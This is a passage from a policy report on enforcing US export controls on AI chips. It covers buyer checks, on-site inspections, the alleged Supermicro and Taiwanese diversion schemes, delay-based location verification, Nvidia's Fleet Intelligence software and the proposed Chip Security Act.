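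They rate these checks "medium" in effectiveness, meaning that a check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated evader can get around it. The rating is their judgment, not a detection rate measured by testing. They recommend the checks for screening before export and say that sellers cannot use them for monitoring afterwards. A seller could search the registers again a year later and discover a new owner, but it would not learn whether the servers were still in Johor.

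Avellar and Grunewald give the same "medium" rating to independent audits of sellers' customer checks. An auditor could establish whether a seller had researched its buyers or only filed their forms. But sellers would have to report which customers were large enough to need an audited check, and a seller that wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave some out. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS compare the reports with its shipment records to find omissions.

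### What a determined buyer can get past

The easiest way to get around a check is to forge the papers. A reseller that only filed the allegedly fake contracts in the Janford case would have had a complete set of documents. Getting records directly from the register or the data centre defeats simple forgery, but not every country publishes who owns its companies. Missing records also limit the automated platforms, which can connect only the companies and people in their data.

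A buyer may also have no foreign papers to check. In the smuggling case the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, the network allegedly used straw purchasers and told sellers some chips were for customers in the United States. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the manufacturer's labels with an invented brand. Morrison Foerster put the exports and attempted exports at at least $160 million. BIS's flags apply to domestic customers too, but a seller that assumes an American address is safe will not look for them.

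The checks can also count against honest companies. A new cloud company may have few staff, a rented office, a recently formed holding company and no purchases before 2022, as many start-ups do. BIS does not say how many flags justify turning a buyer away, and a cautious seller may refuse a legitimate buyer because confirming that it is legitimate would take too long.

Megaspeed is hard to classify, even with far more information than most sellers have. Its LinkedIn page lists two to ten employees, while its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). Megaspeed says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers. The red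 flags justified an investigation before any sale, but they do not show whether anyone broke the law.

Avellar and Grunewald accept that every method they describe can be evaded, but argue that a check is still worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, and that the costs add up when sellers combine checks. Their argument is more persuasive for some checks than for others. A false business licence or a new website costs very little, but a verified 13-megawatt grid connection costs a great deal, and a smuggler who had to build a data centre to obtain servers would lose much of the profit. Sellers should therefore put more effort into confirming the site than into collecting further statements from the buyer.

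A smuggler can still keep the cost down by working with the owner of a real data centre. The owner can keep the order within what the building could hold, pass the power check and ship the servers on after delivery. The extra cost also depends on what the least careful seller requires. If Dell demands a grid contract and a small reseller asks only for a signature, the smuggler will go to the reseller, and Dell's check will have done little more than delay him while he found another supplier.

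## Inspecting the hardware after delivery

Late in 2024 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China over the previous year. Nvidia then asked the server builders Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to ThePrint's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*, a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. The companies were to verify that these customers still had the Nvidia servers they had bought (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025), which checks before a sale cannot establish.

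Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had so far evaded detection in Supermicro's inspections. A person close to Supermicro said some customers had copied their servers' serial numbers onto other machines. In some cases, smugglers also altered the serial numbers recorded in a server's operating system.

Nobody can tell from five successful smugglers' accounts how often the inspections failed, because people Supermicro caught may not have talked to reporters. But if those accounts are right, a machine with the expected serial number may not be the one the seller delivered.

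### Lists, serial numbers and site visits

Avellar and Grunewald describe an on-site inspection step by step. They expect BIS or an accredited outside auditor to carry it out, but a seller with a contractual right to enter the building can follow much the same procedure.

Before the visit, the buyer sends an inventory list with serial numbers, a plan showing which rack holds which machine, and shipping and receiving records. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors count the hardware, read the serial numbers on a random sample, and compare them with the export records and the buyer's equipment database. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, then write a report on any discrepancies.

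Inspectors need to know what should be in the building, and often nobody has a complete list. BIS's licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, which may differ from what a site holds today. The EAR's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though BIS requires them from Data Center Validated End Users, a class of pre-approved sites that must also report twice a year. A server builder knows which serial numbers it shipped, but if the machines went through a distributor and a reseller, it may not know which of them should be at a particular address.

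An inspection can still be useful without a full list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who expects a very large number of chips has good reason to suspect a violation if the building could not house them.

### How many servers to check

Suppose the Malaysian rental company in the earlier example received its 1,000 servers and then sent 100 to China. An inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. If a share *p* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing server is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here that is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent.

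Suppose an inspector asks to see a random sample from an order of 1,000 servers. If half the servers are missing, a sample of five has a 97 per cent chance of including a missing one. If only 10 are missing, a sample of 20 has an 18 per cent chance, and the inspector would need to ask for about 260 servers to raise it to 95 per cent. A small random sample will therefore probably expose a buyer that has shipped on a large part of its order, but could easily miss the loss of a few servers.

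The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the serial numbers. If the buyer chooses which 20 machines to show, it could have sold the other 980. The calculation also assumes that the buyer cannot pass off another machine as a missing one. Reading more labels does not help if every missing server has a convincing stand-in with the right label.

### Checking without a visit

Site visits take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. They also assess several cheaper methods. They score effectiveness and intrusiveness, and discuss cost without scoring it separately.

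| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Mostly review time, much of which software could save |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, because inspectors must travel and check equipment by hand |
| Remote inspection through installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Lower than a visit |
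| Video walkthrough under an auditor's direction | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit, with no fixed cameras to install |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | No travel to the site, but secure storage and trained staff to receive the chips |

A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shells and brokers that exist to supply forbidden customers would all find the method hard to evade. Like the ratings for customer checks, these ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. The authors assumed a competent inspector from BIS or an accredited firm, so a seller's own visit may not deserve the same score.

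In a video walkthrough, the buyer's staff carry a camera through the data centre while the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor may ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Fixed cameras can watch a site for longer, but the buyer has more time to work out how to fool them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving each camera a cryptographic identity and placing it in view of at least one other, so that another camera records anyone who tampers with it.

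Nobody yet uses random return requests to enforce export controls. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry, which it would first have to create. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A company whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to get them back in time. Staff would have to examine what arrived, because the owner could send a replica or put the requested number on another chip.

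Data centres already remove chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. They conclude that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work. That may be too optimistic if BIS wants a useful sample from each site. The Johor site would have 8,000 chips and replace about 36 a year at that rate, so a request for 20 would increase that year's removals by more than half. Those 20 would still be only 0.25 per cent of the site's chips, and BIS could lend the owner replacements from a reserve stock.

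A seller could try the same method without waiting for a registry. Its contract could require the buyer to deliver a few named chips to a local service centre within two days, with the seller lending replacements in the meantime. The seller would pay for shipping and the replacements, and some customers would object to losing control of their hardware. The seller could reduce both problems by limiting requests to buyers that had raised red flags.

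All these methods check only what the buyer has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem in Iraq, where its inspections of declared facilities failed to detect a clandestine nuclear-weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose using software that reports a running chip's location to decide where to send inspectors.

### The audits in the Supermicro case

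The Justice Department unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 against three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president for business development, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

The three allegedly had a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repackage them and send them to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. People familiar with the matter identified Company-1 as a Bangkok firm with a key role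 in Thailand's national AI effort, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). If they are right, checking the buyer's line of business would probably have found nothing suspicious.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often mistakenly give this as the amount diverted. In its announcement, the Justice Department gives a figure for diversion in only one short period, alleging that at least about $510 million of servers, roughly a fifth of the purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent "massive quantities" of servers to China overall, but they give no total.

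By the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2024, Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer and brought in about $99.7 million in revenue that quarter, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits.

Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to remove the holds and weaken the audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the indictment alleges that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. The defendants also allegedly pressed compliance staff to authorise shipments.

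Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for inspections by filling storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Supermicro audited one warehouse in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

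The Justice Department calls the December staging an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it deceived the officials. In a letter after the charges, Supermicro (2026) wrote that the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and its own compliance team.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the four counts covered export-control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court.

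Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations, and Sun's guilty plea does not prove them.

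### The Taiwanese case

Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors in Keelung, northern Taiwan, charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery on 24 August 2026 over the alleged export to China of Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The eight include one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Supermicro's. A ninth person faces charges in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor.

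The defendants allegedly had to get past several controls. A buyer must be on an Nvidia whitelist and supply documents about the end user, according to Focus Taiwan. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, citing a prosecutors' document, reports that company staff must also visit customers who order more than eight high-end servers. The alleged scheme involved an order for 130. Prosecutors said the defendants were "fully aware" of the companies' "rigorous internal control procedures" and colluded with one another, according to an earlier Taipei Times report.

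The prosecutors told reporters that breaking US chip controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan. They are seeking sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants, according to The Korea Times (2026). The offence of breach of trust roughly means betraying interests that a person has a duty to protect, such as an employer's. Nvidia's and Supermicro's internal rules therefore probably help the prosecution show that an employee who disguised an end user was acting against the company. In a country without its own controls on these exports, a supplier's policy may give prosecutors a case they would otherwise lack.

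### Who inspects, and what they test

After the Supermicro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommended that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them against the names submitted beforehand, look for signs of tampering on labels and confirm that the equipment works. These precautions mainly address deception by the people being inspected. They achieve little if the inspector is helping the buyer, and in both cases the alleged conspirators included the sellers' own staff.

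A sales office should therefore not choose the inspector for its own customer. Supermicro could have its compliance department in another country assign one shortly before the visit, and Supermicro should pay for the inspector's travel and meals itself. It could also hire an outside auditor with no stake in the sale, though an auditor that depends on Supermicro for repeat business may hesitate to report bad news about a large customer.

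Inspectors' financial independence would not have been enough in this case. The Commerce Department earned nothing from Company-1's orders, but its inspectors allegedly saw the same replicas as Supermicro's auditors.

The inspector also needs to choose what to examine. In 2024 Supermicro's board commissioned a review of 11 export transactions that its former accounting firm, EY, had noted. *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the reviewer found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. According to the indictment, the alleged scheme began around October 2023. It is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, but a review limited to them could not clear the rest of Supermicro's sales.

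At a data centre, the inspector should choose which serial numbers to check on arrival, and the seller should give as little notice as the contract allows, because a customer with a month's warning has time to bring in replicas. Unannounced visits are harder for a seller than for a government because a commercial customer can reasonably refuse to let strangers into a secure building without notice. The two sides might compromise on a contract that requires 24 hours' notice.

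Switching on the alleged replicas would have exposed them immediately. An inspector can do this test even in a warehouse by switching on a sample of servers one at a time, which would take about 10 kilowatts for a server like those in the Johor example. Liquid-cooled systems would be harder to run there. But keeping large numbers of expensive servers in boxes already calls for an explanation, since the customer earns nothing from them until it installs them.

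A running server can still display a false serial number, as the smugglers' accounts from 2024 suggest. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a stronger test, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a fresh challenge, and only a chip with the right key can answer correctly. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks first, or the buyer could pass the challenge to the real chip in China and send back its answer.

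The cryptographic check takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers for screening and the cryptographic check for confirmation. For a high-risk customer, running the check on a small random sample would make more sense than reading every label. If 100 of 1,000 servers were missing, a sample of 20 would probably reveal the loss, but reading all 1,000 labels might not, because the labels could still match.

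### Who can lift a hold

David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer, told Gerut that Supermicro's compliance team had apparently not detected the scheme. But prosecutors say the team saw reasons for concern and held shipments while Company-1's purchases were still growing. It lacked either the proof or the authority to keep holding the shipments.

Compliance staff would have found it difficult to resist Liaw, who had an interest in sales as head of business development and influence over their employer as a co-founder and director. A rule that only compliance staff may release a shipment does not protect them from pressure by someone that senior. A seller could require a written reason for every release, with the evidence that resolved the red flag, and notify its independent directors whenever anyone responsible for sales asks for a release.

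Holds also matter because inspections come late. Supermicro's August 2025 audit took place about three months after $510 million of servers allegedly went to China, so even a perfect audit could only have discovered that diversion and helped prevent more. At the alleged rate of about $170 million a week, a seller that inspects every three months could have many servers diverted between visits. It can limit this risk by delivering in batches and releasing each one only after an inspector has seen the previous batch running.

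An honest buyer may find this slow, especially if it has customers waiting, and a competitor might promise the whole order at once. But the seller has a legal reason not to give in. If sales staff get a hold lifted without resolving the red flag behind it, the company will have shipped despite a written record of its own suspicion, which BIS may later treat as evidence of knowledge.

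## Software that reports where a chip is

An inspection shows where servers are on one day, and months may pass before the next. Between inspections, a running chip that is connected to a network can supply evidence of its location. The main technique is delay-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known place. Nvidia has built a version of this into its monitoring software. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of location check for advanced chips sold abroad.

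### From reply time to distance

Each modern AI chip has a unique cryptographic key, which an inspector can use to confirm the chip's identity on site. The same key makes it possible to check the chip's location remotely. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered and measures the round-trip time, which limits how far away the chip can be.

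The message had to reach the chip and come back in that time, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark server is at most half of what the signal could have covered:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 kilometres away.

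Suppose Nvidia runs a landmark server in Singapore and wants to check the servers in the Johor data centre from the earlier example, just across the strait. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to respond, even over a straight cable. A chip that responds in 5 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen.

| Reply time at the Singapore server | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Bangkok? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
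|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | No | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | Yes | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes | Yes |

The method is better at ruling out locations than at identifying one, because a slow reply proves much less than a fast one. The 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested or indirect connection. Any time the chip spends signing the number also counts as travel time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

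More landmark servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of every server it answered. They help most when they are close to the chip. Hanoi, for example, is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip's reply would have to reach a landmark server there within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip was not in China. A real network may not be that fast even for a chip in Hanoi.

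Some diversion barely changes the reply time. If the Johor company sold its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the next building, the reply time would be almost the same, although the sale would be an in-country transfer that needs a licence. The reply time also does not show who is renting the chip's computing power.

### Chips that never answer

A chip must be installed in a data centre and connected before it can answer a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. No location software would have reported the Supermicro servers' alleged journey to China while it was happening.

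If a supplier set a deadline for each server's first report, it could still learn something from a missing one. The replicas that the Supermicro defendants allegedly put in storage could never have sent a report. If Supermicro had required every server to report within, say, 90 days of delivery, Company-1 would have had to explain why thousands had not. A server might miss the deadline for innocent reasons, such as a late grid connection or a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security. A missed deadline would therefore justify sending an inspector, but the supplier would need other evidence before it accused anyone.

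Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "high" in effectiveness and "not invasive". They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software on the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Even the highest annual figure is about 2.5 per cent of the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The estimates exclude the staff needed to follow up slow or missing replies, which could be a large part of the work.

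A determined smuggler can interfere with the measurements, so proponents of location checks recommend a central registry of where each chip belongs and many landmark servers near high-risk countries. The registry would also help against careless smugglers, since a reply from Thailand is suspicious only if someone knows that the chip should be in Malaysia. Researchers have made a rudimentary version of the location check work on Nvidia's H100.

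### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's own product is called Fleet Intelligence. By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was running in, according to a Reuters report relayed by The American Bazaar. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can.

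Nvidia presents the product to customers mainly as a maintenance tool. In its first announcement, it called the product an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said its chips have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reports power use, temperature, workload, memory, network links, errors and software versions to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It has published the agent's source code so customers can see what data leaves their machines. It describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change how a server is set up.

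Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* initially supported the Hopper generation of data-centre chips, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Its release notes show that version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, including the A100. The service therefore covers most of the Nvidia chips a smuggler would want.

The cryptographic check has narrower coverage, because Nvidia supports it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, Nvidia has to rely more on what the customer's server reports. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects measurements signed with the chip's own certificate. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows only that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, so a smuggled Blackwell chip in Shenzhen could pass.

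Customers supply some of the location data. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide tells them to enrol each machine themselves and to give the agent a "compute zone", a label that groups machines by data centre, state or country. Like the address on an end-user certificate, the label is the customer's own statement of where the machine is. The release notes list separate location fields but do not explain how the service fills them or how precise they are. An auditor would need to know whether a location came from a measured delay or from a label before deciding how much to trust it.

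### What happens when something looks wrong

The customer is usually the first to hear about a problem. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers decide which alerts to receive by email, Slack or an automated message to their own systems. They can also mute an alert for their whole fleet. The guide describes alerts for faults, low disk space and security problems, but none for a chip that appears in another country. It also does not describe a procedure for Nvidia to question the customer or inform BIS.

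This makes sense for a maintenance tool, since the customer has to replace failing parts. It works poorly for catching a customer who is diverting servers, because that customer would receive the warning and could ignore it.

Other features could help an outside auditor. The service records when each machine last contacted it, and customers can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which would make later changes to the report detectable. Since version 1.7, customers have been able to set the service to remove machines automatically after a period offline. The removed machines still appear in inventory reports, and according to the release notes, the service keeps an audit trail of them. An auditor should ask for the list of removed machines, because a server that has stopped reporting may have failed or been taken elsewhere.

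Nvidia may have its own legal reason to look at the data, which its cloud service receives in the normal course of business. If the data showed that servers enrolled in Malaysia were responding from China, Nvidia would probably have "knowledge" of a violation, and choosing not to look might count as self-blinding. BIS has not published guidance on how these principles apply to a monitoring service.

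### From an option to a condition of supply

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, and a company that planned to divert servers would not install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for compute rental providers outside the United States, which it calls "neoclouds". Nvidia said the purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it would continue its physical checks at customers' sites.

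The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips in the field, about a dozen times the 8,000 in the Johor order but fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Nvidia's own cloud service. The new requirement should increase coverage. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the wider compliance programme has implications for Nvidia's sales partners abroad, particularly those with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

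Compute rental is a convenient cover for smugglers, so it is reasonable to start with these providers. But the announcement does not extend the requirement to foreign companies that buy servers for their own use. Company-1 in the Supermicro case allegedly ordered its servers on that basis.

A provider could also enrol only part of its fleet. If the Johor company enrolled 900 of its 1,000 servers, its dashboard would show 900 healthy machines in the right place. To notice the other 100, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with those delivered to that customer. It would often need delivery records from Dell or Supermicro to do this, and perhaps from a distributor and a reseller. A requirement to install the software will be much more effective if Nvidia also requires those companies to share their records.

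Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has less control over a company that already has all the servers it wants than over one waiting for its next delivery.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may extend location checks well beyond Nvidia's rental customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore using location features on advanced chips.

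The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate". The chips would need it before being exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported. Under the original text, a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need location verification until it was moved to another country or its user or use changed.

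The bill leaves the choice of technology open and would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A dishonest buyer can sign a sworn statement as easily as an end-user certificate, so the law's effect would depend on what the Commerce Department accepted. MIT Technology Review considered signals the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

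The bill's reporting duty may matter as much as the tracking. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Such reports are generally voluntary now, and the location checks would give chipmakers more grounds for suspicion.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the defence bill's chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

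Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to put the Act in the final defence package. According to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee, and the bill had changed little in the negotiations. In early December 2026 the Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the package. If the Act keeps the 180-day deadline and the president signs it before the end of the year, the Commerce Department would have to impose the requirement by about the end of June 2027.

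### Security, trust and remote disabling

Nvidia has argued that controls built into chips would make them less secure. Responding in August 2025 to suggestions that exported chips should have kill switches, the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It warned that hackers could use such features to get into a chip.

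The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page advocating for the bill, replies that the Act forbids these mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). A chipmaker could still add such features, and Congress could require them in a later law. The clause does, however, answer the claim that this bill would force Nvidia to install a kill switch.

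A location check can create a security risk even if it cannot disable the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could compromise the systems that the chips power, including those of US allies. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. The size of the risk depends on the design. Avellar and Grunewald envisage an interface that handles only the challenge and the signed reply. The Center for AI Safety notes that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits instead for data centres that stay offline.

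Nvidia's own conduct has made it harder for the company to argue that remote location checks are unsafe in themselves. Fleet Intelligence collects far more information than a location check needs, including how hard each chip is working, and Nvidia now intends to make some customers install it. The company evidently believes it can run such software safely, though it could still reasonably object to a badly designed government requirement.

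There is also a dispute over whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply, though never in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence suggest the basic technique works, but they don't show how often it would raise false alarms across millions of chips, many of them on slow or unusual networks.

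Foreign data centre operators may hesitate to buy hardware that reports to an American company, especially if they fear that a future US government could use the connection to shut it down. Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, which the company has denied, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Open source code and a read-only agent should reassure some buyers, who can check what the software does.

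China's objections probably cost Nvidia less in sales than they once did. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200 chips there under licence. Eastland does, however, report $2.4 billion in sales of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. For Nvidia's most advanced products, the trust of buyers in places such as Malaysia matters more. Those buyers may accept tracking if the alternative is a longer wait for a licence or no chips.

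Fears of remote disabling have some basis, however. The Act would reveal where a diverted chip was but would not let anyone turn it off, and Foster wants to go further. According to Infobae, he plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A chip without a valid licence would presumably be of little use to a smuggler. But whoever controlled the licences could also cut off a lawful customer, a power that Nvidia says its chips should not contain. Without that power, a supplier that finds its chips in Shenzhen can report them and refuse to service them, but cannot stop them from running.

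## Refusing to sell and withdrawing support

A supplier's strongest sanction against a customer it distrusts is to stop supplying it. Unless it has already accepted an order, Nvidia can turn a buyer away for answering a question badly or refusing to open a crate. It does not need the proof a prosecutor would need in court, or even enough evidence to give it "knowledge" under the EAR. A compute rental provider that depends on Nvidia's chips could lose its business this way long before any court heard a case.

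Suppliers can refuse in several ways, and can combine them.

| Measure | What the supplier does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-buyer list | Sells only to companies that have passed its checks | An approved buyer can still divert what it buys |
| No-sell list | Refuses to supply named companies | A named company can buy through an affiliate or a reseller |
| Suspended shipments | Holds back orders for one buyer or a whole country | Honest buyers in that country wait too |
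| Loss of partner status | Ends benefits such as priority access to new chips | The company may still be able to buy as an ordinary customer |
| Refusal of support | Declines warranty claims, updates and repairs | The machine keeps running until something breaks |

If Nvidia keeps a no-sell list, it has to identify the companies it distrusts, and any of them can come back under a new name. An approved-buyer list stops a renamed company from buying until it passes Nvidia's checks, but honest start-ups also have to pass those checks before they can buy.

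### What an unsupported server is worth

Refusing support is the only one of these measures aimed at hardware that has already been diverted. General Prohibition 10 requires Nvidia to refuse support once it knows that a server is in China without a licence, but a supplier can also refuse earlier, by choice or under its contract.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that smuggled data centres are a dead end because their owners cannot get them serviced, updated or supported, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. The prices that Chinese buyers reportedly pay are hard to reconcile with this, because buyers should demand a discount if the lack of support makes the machines a poor investment. In July 2025 the Financial Times found Chinese distributors selling racks of Nvidia's B200 chips for about $489,000, roughly 50 per cent more than similar products cost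 in the United States, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Some sellers offered to test the chips to show that they would work straight away in an existing data centre. A year later, The Next Web put the price of a server with the newer B300 chips at around $1 million in China, close to double the US list price.

A rough calculation suggests why they don't. Avellar and Grunewald cite a chip failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year at an American supercomputing centre. At that rate, an owner of 1,000 smuggled servers with eight chips each would have to replace 144 chips over four years. The owner could cover those losses by buying 18 extra servers, or 1.8 per cent more, and using them for parts. If chips failed ten times as often without Nvidia's help, the owner would need 18 per cent more. Both figures are well below the premium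 that buyers already pay.

The calculation leaves out failures in cooling, power and networking, and that centre's chips were older models. Huang's argument is probably stronger for the largest Blackwell systems, which weigh nearly two tons and have many more parts that must work together. It is also unclear from the prices what a Chinese buyer would pay for a server with full support. It might be more, in which case refusing support reduces the smuggler's profit. But GZERO Media reports that Chinese universities and research institutes kept acquiring restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, so the risk of a breakdown has evidently not deterred them.

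A support request may be more useful to Nvidia as evidence than as a chance to refuse service. If someone in Shenzhen asks for a repair and gives a genuine serial number, Nvidia can refuse the repair, look up which server builder received the chip and ask that company who bought the machine. But owners of smuggled hardware have strong reasons not to ask for support.

### Nvidia's leverage over server builders

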